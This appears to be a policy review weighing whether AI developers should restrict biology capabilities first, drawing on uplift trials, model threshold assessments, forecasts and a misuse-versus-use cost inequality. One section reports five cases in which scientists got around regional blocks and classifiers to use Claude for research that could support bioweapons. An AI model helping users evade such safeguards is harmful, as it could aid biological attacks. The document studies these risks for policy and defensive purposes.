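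Biological risk was already a widespread priority by then. Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned it. By 2026 the priority also had support outside the industry. In May of that year, *The Economist* called for limits on access in an editorial titled "From cyber-security to biosecurity". As the title suggests, many people by then saw biology as the second field to secure. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a brief on a press report, likewise describes a growing belief among AI executives and biosecurity experts that biology may be next after cybersecurity.

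### The record of biological attacks

The simplest argument against starting with biology is that terrorists have rarely killed anyone with biological weapons. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts the incidents involving these four kinds of weapon from 1990 to 2020 in a University of Maryland database of ideologically motivated attacks, plots and threats by people acting independently of a state.

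| Kind of weapon | Incidents | Deaths | Deaths per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 965 | 2.22 |
| Biological | 123 | 19 | 0.15 |
| Radiological | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Chemical incidents were more than three times as common as biological ones, and each killed about fourteen times as many people on average. A regulator using only these figures would restrict chemistry first. And 51 of the biological incidents involved ricin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person.

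Other sources count fewer incidents, partly because Tin and colleagues include threats and count some toxins as biological weapons. All the counts of deaths are small. *From pandemics to preparedness*, a 2025 review, cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, in which the anthrax letters were again the only fatal case. A separate list of 24 biological crimes over 25 years includes one death.

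CNAS describes two ways of reading this history. The less worried camp says biological weapons are far harder to make and use than most outsiders realise, and points out that decades of warnings have not been followed by a major attack. The more worried camp thinks the barriers are falling, so past failures are a poor guide to the future. Anthropic says its own staff also debate the size of the risk, and it calls AI-enabled biological attack a low-probability, high-impact scenario.

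Millett and Snyder-Beattie answer the historical objection by comparing how likely attacks of different sizes are with how many people they kill. Earlier studies of terrorism with biological and chemical weapons found that an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. An attack that kills 1,000 people would then be about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person, but would still contribute about 30 times as much to the expected number of deaths. This pattern would produce a long run of small incidents, with most of the danger in attacks that have not happened yet. Terrorism in general has been like this, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 causing the vast majority of American terrorism deaths.

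This reply supports paying attention to rare disasters, but not to biology in particular, because the studies behind the pattern combined biological and chemical attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also call their extrapolation naive and treat the results as rough first guesses. The case for putting biology ahead of chemistry has to rest on contagion, and there is almost no record of contagion from terrorist attacks. States have done more harm: Japanese biological attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one set off a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. Those attacks indicate how much harm biological weapons can do, but they had a government behind them, so they don't indicate what a small group could do.

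Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, agrees in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that few people want to cause mass death with biology, but says the number is not zero. He adds that the public record may be incomplete because governments classify information about foiled plots. Jeff Alstott, a former US national security official, told a Senate committee in 2023 that the classified record held "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state groups tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. Outsiders cannot check how close those calls were. The testimony weakens the claim that nobody has tried, but it can't be used to estimate how often an attempt might succeed.

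### Cyberattacks and the neglected weapons

A second objection is that a company trying to prevent the most harm this year might start with hacking instead. Amodei acknowledges that attackers have already used AI to lead cyberattacks, including large ones and state-sponsored espionage, but he knows of no biological attack in which AI played a part. The usual reply is that defenders can learn from frequent cyberattacks, whereas they could learn from a first large epidemic only after it had done great harm.

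The reply is reasonable, but it supports treating biology and cybersecurity differently more than it supports addressing biology first. Developers can work on both at once, and they have. OpenAI has tracked cybersecurity alongside biology since before 2025, and Anthropic initially reserved Claude Mythos Preview for cyber defenders and operators of critical software. "Biology first" is best understood as a claim about where strict limits are easiest to justify before any attack has occurred.

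In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a commentary in TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) welcome the work on pandemics but think that companies and their advisers have fixed on one scenario, the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and under-examined states and organised terrorist groups. They also see gaps in testing. Chemical weapons, improvised explosives and non-contagious biological agents each involve different technical steps, so a model's score on questions about pandemic viruses may be a poor guide to how much it could help with any of them. Hersman and Nelson say that some companies publish tests for pandemic risk without reporting whether the same models could assist a chemical or explosive attack.

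OpenAI's framework places chemical and biological threats in one category but uses biological tests as the indicator for both. A future model that was unusually strong in chemistry but ordinary in virology could therefore stay below the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 protections cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, so safeguards can extend beyond biology even when testing focuses on it. Neither company's special category includes conventional explosives, although ordinary refusal training may still cover them.

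Hersman and Nelson also argue that smaller threats can give warning of larger ones. Someone who asks an AI system about a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological attack later, and monitoring only for pandemic threats would miss that warning. They want governments and companies to pool their information, because governments hold classified intelligence about weapons and the groups that seek them, while companies see suspicious behaviour by their users.

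Supporters of a biology-first approach can answer that staff and testing budgets are limited and should go first to the field with the largest possible harm. This is a better argument for restricting biology first than for testing it first. Every added restriction blocks some legitimate users, which is a good reason to begin where the possible harm is greatest. Testing a model's knowledge of chemistry or explosives takes money and expert time but blocks nobody, and developers could do it while keeping their strictest limits on contagious agents.

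## How much does AI help someone who wants to cause biological harm?

The case for restricting AI's capabilities in biology depends heavily on how much AI raises an attacker's chance of success. Nobody can measure that directly, so researchers rely on substitutes such as written questions, laboratory exercises and tests of the models themselves, and the results differ widely. AI made novices several times more accurate on computer-based tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial it made no clear difference to how many people finished the work.

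### Written and computer-based trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 100 participants. Half were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about the stages of a biological attack, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used AI.

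GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the biologists and by 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. Answers written with GPT-4 were slightly more complete, but they took just as long and were no more inventive. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift". The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret because only the biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions.

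That trial is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is far weaker than current models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes a later trial by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a science or engineering background, could program, and worked either with AI or without it throughout. People working without AI could search the internet but had to avoid AI summaries. The trial had eight sets of tasks, with time limits of up to 13 hours.

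AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, slightly more than tripling it. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. AI made no clear difference on the eighth, where the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based. The researchers suspect that finding the right paper would otherwise have been a large part of the work. If so, some of the benefit of AI comes from searching the literature quickly, which is a real but limited advantage over a search engine.

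Experts also answered four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues. The AI models alone often beat the novices using them, probably in part because novices sometimes distrusted correct answers. About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

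The trial had some ordinary weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were allowed to use AI, the researchers could not completely rule out secret AI use in the group without it, and a few of the questions were available online. None of these seems large enough to explain a threefold difference. The trial also required no laboratory work, which is a more important limitation.

### Laboratory trials

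*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory volunteered to attempt the same three-day laboratory procedure, which is common in biological research and used harmless materials. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

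Three of the five volunteers with AI completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. In groups this small, a difference at least that large in favour of AI would occur about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which muddies the comparison. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe the result as consistent with uplift, but not as proof of it. They suggest that future studies focus on how AI helps people and where it fails them. Their volunteers found o1's answers too long, and reading them slowed the work. A version of ChatGPT with video and sound, which the team tried earlier, often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

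Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters known as safety classifiers.

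Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of a demanding virology project, with safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The main measure, which the researchers announced in advance, was the share of participants who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Assessors judged completion without knowing which group each participant was in.

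| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The figures in the first row represent four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order, so this row is very weak evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. A panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The work was much harder than the researchers or the panel had expected, with or without AI, so if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

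The AI group did better on most of the other measures. It had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and it completed the cell-culture task about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Even the top of the range is below the gain that Scale AI and SecureBio found on computer-based tasks.

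Multiplying someone's chance of success by 1.4 makes little difference if they had almost no chance to begin with. If an untrained person has a one in a million chance of completing a whole weapons project, the increase raises it to 1.4 in a million. The same increase would matter far more for someone who already had a realistic chance, but the trial did not include such people.

### Why tests and laboratory work disagree

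The gap between the two large trials probably comes from differences in their tasks and participants. Both trials used AI models of the same generation, so model quality cannot explain it.

Experts write most biology test questions and include all the relevant facts in correct technical language. A novice in a laboratory must notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. An expert can recognise a bad suggestion and ask a better question. In the Active Site trial, the models often got exact details wrong on one task. Participants with AI requested their materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

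Some skills are also easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Another possibility is that the novices used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph might have shown a problem they could not put into words. However, the people who used AI most or uploaded the most pictures did no better on the cell-culture task, the only one with enough successes for this analysis. More practice with chatbots may therefore not be enough. Hong and colleagues think that tests may exaggerate how much AI helps untrained novices, while their own trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve.

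When a project has many steps, counting only the people who finish can also miss real progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 people without AI get through the early steps, and one in ten of those completes a final step on which AI gives no help, so five people finish. If AI raises the number who get through the early steps to 70, seven people finish. AI has helped 20 more people through the early steps, but a trial with 100 people in each group could not reliably distinguish seven successes from five. The pattern at Active Site was similar, with gains at nearly every step but none in the number of people who completed the whole sequence.

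Scores on written tests are therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. They may be a better measure of how much it helps trained biologists, who can judge its answers and act on them. The laboratory results are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate the worst that the newest models could do.

### What the newest models can do

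The most recent evidence comes from tests of the models themselves. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes, describes the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model has reached the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make a known weapon. It has reached the second, CB-2, if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. According to the notes, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 by April 2026 and could save even experts a substantial amount of time. Anthropic still considered the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of misuse "very low but not negligible".

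Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview also describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a difficult piece of virology, some with AI and some with only the internet. Those with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the others. The difference was statistically significant, whereas OpenAI had not found a significant gain for trained people in 2024. The trial tested only planning, and the evaluators did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

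Anthropic again decided that the model underlying both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty. Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model. Biology questions flagged in Fable go to Opus 5, which could still give a beginner meaningful help if its own safeguards failed.

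Anthropic explains "significant uplift" in these assessments as giving an attacker capabilities they could not find elsewhere. The term is unrelated to statistical significance. The definition does not specify how much more likely the attacker would be to succeed, and no experiment has measured that for a well-resourced group. A model can also give significant uplift without reaching CB-2, for example if it supplies something a team of experts lacked but could not replace one of them.

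Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning behind these judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises how much of the published evidence depends on evaluations that require a lot of work by human experts. Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026, before it released Fable 5. Expert evaluations may be the best available method for a question this difficult, but they are slow to repeat, and readers have to trust the people who made them.

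Independent testing gives clearer evidence of what the models know. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks difficult practical questions. Scale AI and SecureBio had used the same test in their trial with novices, so the results can be compared.

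| Who answered | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5% |
| Experts without AI | 22% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 28% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | 61% |

A novice who copied GPT-6.2 Astra's answers would now score almost three times as high as the experts. SecureBio excluded questions that the model refused, so the 61% score measures the model's knowledge rather than how much of it the public could get.

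SecureBio describes the changes in the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as mixed, with no distinct step up in ability. The model scored about three percentage points higher on this test than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but worse on two other tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio did find strong results on longer assignments, such as rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. The gap between what models know and what a beginner can do with that knowledge may therefore have widened since 2025, but only repeating the laboratory trial with current models would show whether it has.

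### Five cases from September 2026

Until 2026 there was almost no public evidence of people using commercial AI systems for potentially dangerous biological work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support developing biological weapons. The scientists in all five cases got around the company's blocks on users in certain regions, and none used Fable or Mythos.

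The first case concerned a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The work was planned for a military research institute and involved chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, but Claude later helped edit some of the project's written material. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers limited this researcher to some of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that these models had given little help beyond clerical work on data and study design.

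In the third case, a user produced an entire grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The fourth and fifth cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person, and the researchers presented both projects largely as searches for new medicines. The classifiers did not block the third project and barely hindered the last two, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons. Anthropic investigated these cases and then banned the accounts.

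Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant to do harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger. It also notes that they may not have known the final purpose of their work. Thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told the *New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. He still considered such research by a military institution concerning.

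Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

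Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious, saying in Gounder (2026), *Anthropic report*, that nobody can tell from the published cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world and threaten public health, so there are ordinary reasons to study them. Military institutes, including American ones, research infectious diseases to protect their troops. The hidden accounts could be a sign of a secret programme, or of scientists who wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke anonymously to Gounder, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks to get the help their American and European colleagues already have.

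Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's does. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publication records, their funding and other signs of an active weapons programme before drawing a conclusion, but Anthropic published very little of that. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude is making worse.

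The cases also provide little evidence of uplift in the strict sense. A virologist can write a grant application without AI, so finishing one in an hour mainly shows that AI saved time. But the cases do show that trained scientists with access to laboratories want these models enough to get around the rules. Anthropic adds that its tests once clearly showed that models such as Claude Opus 4 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say the same of its current models.

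### What the sceptics got right

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review by Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, argued that research on the subject was immature because many studies were speculative or used weak methods that were not fully explained. It examined claims about language models and biological design tools, and concluded that the systems available at the time posed no immediate risk. It called for clearer accounts of how AI could lead to harm and better tests of those accounts.

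Later studies have addressed part of this criticism. The Active Site trial was large for its field, had a randomly chosen comparison group and fixed its main measure in advance. In the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet, which counters the common objection that a chatbot only repeats what anyone can find online. The criticism about transparency still applies to the companies' own assessments. The better studies also give the sceptics some support, since the most careful laboratory trial found only weak evidence that AI helps beginners.

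The virologist Angela Rasmussen makes a similar complaint in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), writing that people in biosecurity often present imagined "scenarios" when they have no evidence for their claims. This is a fair objection to some of the public debate. It does not apply to trials with comparison groups, but it is a useful caution about surveys of opinion. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology of over 100 national security specialists, 70% of whom said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI would help less skilled people and states, which is the claim with the weakest laboratory evidence.

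In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that money, equipment and published science have often not been enough to produce biological weapons. The book examines large state programmes, including the Soviet and American ones, and smaller efforts, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo's. Much of the necessary skill was tacit, and people learned it by working beside others who already had it. Teams also needed stable staff, competent managers and free communication, which are hard to maintain in a secret project.

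The evidence on hands-on skill is mixed. Very few people in the Active Site trial completed the core sequence, as Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would predict. But more than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at the cell-culture task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Some tacit skills are evidently easier to learn from videos and repeated practice than specialists had assumed.

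RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* disputes that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. It argues that much of what a technical project needs can be put into words, which AI models can supply, and that safety assessments create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge to stop attackers. Its evidence, drawn from past cases and conversations with three models from 2024, supports the claim that models can describe technical work accurately, but does not establish that a beginner could then do the work. When Active Site tested that with stronger models, most participants failed.

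None of these trials tested Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisation. The Active Site participants each worked alone in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a workplace, keep a secret, hold a team together or combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would also have to do all of this, so a novice who succeeded in the trial would still be a long way from having a weapon. AI could weaken the organisational barrier in future. For example, a model that reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold would replace some of the scarce experts that a secret programme has to recruit and keep.

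Both barriers matter less for people who already have the skills and institutional access. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases appear to have had training, and some had access to suitable laboratories. They are closer to the sophisticated actors who worry most biosecurity experts than to the undergraduates at Active Site, and neither laboratory trial included anyone like them.

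## When do the benefits of a restriction outweigh its costs?

Restricting AI capabilities in biology affects both attackers and ordinary scientists, because they often ask similar questions. Whether a restriction is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful work it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) set out a way to weigh the two in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They usually prefer to leave AI capabilities alone and deal with misuse later, but they argue that some misuse is too dangerous for that.

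### Stopping misuse early or late

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. First, someone acquires the ability to do harm, which often requires things besides an AI system, such as chemicals. Then the misuse causes harm, for example when a fraudulent email reaches a victim or a fake image spreads online. Finally, courts punish the offender, companies compensate victims and officials change the rules in response. Filters, vetting of users, decisions to withhold a model's weights and controls on the sale of dangerous chemicals all act at the first stage.

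Measures at the later stages are usually more precise, because people know more by then. A model asked how best to hack a network cannot tell whether the user is a criminal or a security professional hired by the network's owner, but a police officer investigating a break-in can find out. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, adds that a rule against any text about violence would also stop a model from discussing a violent novel. Societies therefore deal with most misuse after it happens, but there are exceptions. Commercial drones come with software that makes them hover at the edge of restricted areas, and a treaty restricts many of the chemicals used in chemical weapons.

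On this account, limiting an AI capability is most justified when misuse would cause severe harm, when later measures would work poorly on their own, and when developers can target misuse without blocking much else. A limit can still be justified if only some of these conditions hold.

One of Anderljung and Hazell's examples is a drug-discovery model that researchers showed in 2021 could list more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. The possible harm was severe and defence after an attack would be difficult, so they favour offering such models only through the developer's own servers. A filter would hold back highly toxic results, scientists working on countermeasures could apply for approval, and a log would help the police. Because some people could still train their own model, Anderljung and Hazell think checks by companies that make chemicals to order probably matter even more than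 limits on the AI.

The other example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a fraudulent message for one specific victim. Such a message looks much like ordinary marketing, so a filter on the AI model would also block many legitimate business requests. Better spam filters for recipients would probably do more good.

As in the toxin case, the harm from biological misuse could be severe and the later defences are weak. It is much less clear whether developers can target a biology restriction well enough.

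### The tradeoff as an inequality

The misuse-use tradeoff can take the form of an inequality. A restriction is worth having if

share of misuse stopped × expected harm from misuse > share of legitimate use lost × value of legitimate use

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year misuse of a model would cause $100 million of expected harm and legitimate use is worth $1 billion. A restriction that stops 60% of the misuse and loses 5% of the legitimate use prevents $60 million of harm and costs $50 million, so its benefits outweigh its costs. If it lost 7% of the legitimate use, it would cost $70 million, which is more than the harm it prevents.

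Anderljung and Hazell express the same comparison as two ratios multiplied together. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of use, which is 0.1 in this example. The targetedness ratio is the share of harm that the restriction prevents divided by the share of value that it destroys, which is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. The product is 1.2, and a restriction passes whenever the product is above 1. (One sentence of the paper defines targetedness the other way up, but its equation has misuse on top.)

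The three conditions all affect this calculation. Severe harm raises the value ratio, and good targeting raises the other ratio. The restriction prevents less harm if later measures already prevent most of it.

Targetedness depends partly on how often the restriction catches misuse, how often it flags legitimate use by mistake, and what happens after a flag. If flagged questions fall back to a weaker model, a vaccine researcher loses only the difference between the two models' answers, but an attacker also keeps some help. Compared with refusing to answer, a fallback therefore reduces both sides of the inequality, and it improves the balance only if it preserves a larger share of the value than of the harm.

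*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of how to test biology assistants, calls the refusal rate too coarse a measure. It records whether the system allows, warns, redacts or refuses, and tracks how much useful performance remains and how much legitimate access users lose. It makes no claim about how far safeguards reduce real-world biological risk, which it did not measure. The loss to legitimate users is generally easier to test than the reduction in risk.

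The inequality leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of restrictions. Safeguards take money to build and run, and monitoring can intrude on privacy. Academics who lose access to the best models are also less able to find those models' faults. But preventing misuse can make a technology more useful to everyone. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, and few would want to use email with that much spam.

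### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if nearly all requests are harmless. In a hypothetical example, users send a million biology requests, of which ten are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is about 10,000 false alarms. An improved version that catches just as many malicious requests but has 85% fewer false alarms still produces about 1,500 of them.

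| | Original classifier | 85% fewer false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught, out of 10 | 9.9 on average | 9.9 on average |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,500 |
| Malicious share of all flagged requests | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 150 |
| Staff time to review every flag, at five minutes each | 833 hours | 125 hours |

The original classifier classifies 99% of requests correctly, but 999 of every 1,000 people it flags have done nothing wrong, so a company that banned every flagged user would ban almost only innocent people. Even after the improvement, a flag is a poor reason to suspect anyone. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking for users who repeatedly produce suspicious material, since that is better evidence than a single request.

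The restriction can still be worthwhile despite this many false positives. With the original classifier, the restriction is worth having if the expected harm from an average malicious request is more than about 1,000 times the value lost on an average false positive. With the improved version, about 150 times is enough. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, saying that misuse could be catastrophic.

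Assigning dollar values to the example shows how sensitive the answer is. Suppose each false positive costs its user $5 of lost value, so that 10,000 of them cost $50,000. The restriction then pays for itself if the average malicious request carries about $5,000 of expected harm. Righetti equates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. At that rate, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $20 trillion, and a one in four billion chance of causing it would justify blocking a request.

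Almost any filter would meet a threshold this low, which is again the problem with very small probabilities and very large harms. But the $5 figure leaves out rare, large losses from false positives. If just one of the 10,000 false positives delayed a treatment and 100 people died as a result, the cost would be about $800 million. For the filter to be worthwhile, each malicious request would then need about a 1 in 250,000 chance of leading to the epidemic, some 16,000 times the earlier threshold. An analyst who counts unlikely disasters from misuse but only everyday inconvenience from restriction will nearly always favour restriction.

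Blocking a request also doesn't always prevent the harm. The person may give up, or may find the same information in a textbook or another model. The share of misuse stopped is therefore lower than the classifier's detection rate, possibly much lower.

### What forecasters expect

The expected harm from misuse is the hardest term to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it.

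| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The influenza scenario, with safeguards added | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, safeguards would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. This reduction does not start from the 1.5% estimate. Each epidemic in the forecast kills more than 100,000 people, so the reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

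These safeguards go well beyond a limit on biology questions. The respondents assumed that leading developers had to keep their models' weights private and protect their safeguards against bypassing, and that major economies required synthesis screening. Their answers support these measures in combination, but don't show how much of the benefit would remain if one company restricted biology on its own model while others published their models' weights.

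Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. Taken literally, the respondents' forecasts would now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%.

A later survey gives a reason for doubt. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 experts and forecasters answered a similar question in connection with the Active Site laboratory trial. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, although o3 had passed the virology test by then, so they do not seem to have treated the test result as a fivefold increase in danger. The comparison is rough, because the panels were different and the later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

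Three months later, 65 of them learned that AI had made no clear difference to how many novices finished the trial's core tasks. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell slightly, to 0.2%. The respondents' median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat.

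Specialist knowledge did not make people better at predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40% of the novices with AI to finish, and the median generalist forecaster expected 16%, but only about 5% did. Estimates of the larger risk also varied widely. In the first round of this survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, 200 times higher. The benefits of many restrictions would outweigh their costs at the higher figure but not at the lower one.

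### What critics think restrictions cost

Nobody has made a comparable forecast of how many lives would be lost or discoveries prevented by a biology restriction. Critics mostly point to what AI might do for medicine and to individual cases.

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, says leading models could save millions of lives by speeding up the discovery and testing of treatments. The biologist fears that alarming public statements by AI companies will lead governments to impose harsh rules on AI and biotechnology. If every new model launched with Fable 5's original safeguards, people could not use these models for undergraduate coursework or questions about their own health. The biologist argues that because all technology is dual-use, whoever wants a restriction should have to prove the danger is exceptional.

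The same post argues that more intelligence will not transform medicine quickly, because biologists must still run slow experiments on complicated living things. This weakens its claim about the costs of restrictions, since scientists lose less when they lose an AI system if laboratory work is limiting their progress. Attackers have to do laboratory work too, so the argument also lowers the estimated benefits of restrictions.

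The biologist's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Anthropic has not published most of its tests for biological danger, so the biologist looked through one of its public biology benchmarks and reported several errors, including a question that asked for the human organ associated with a set of mouse genes. These errors do not show that the unpublished tests are bad, but when a company restricts what other people can do based on its own measurements, it is reasonable to ask for a way to check them.

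Restrictions can also slow the defence against outbreaks. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who worked on biosecurity policy at the FBI, argues that AI's use in biosecurity solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. A restriction that delays work on vaccines or diagnostics loses legitimate benefits and also makes a later attack or natural epidemic more harmful. Giving trusted defenders access to the restricted capabilities is one way to reduce this problem.

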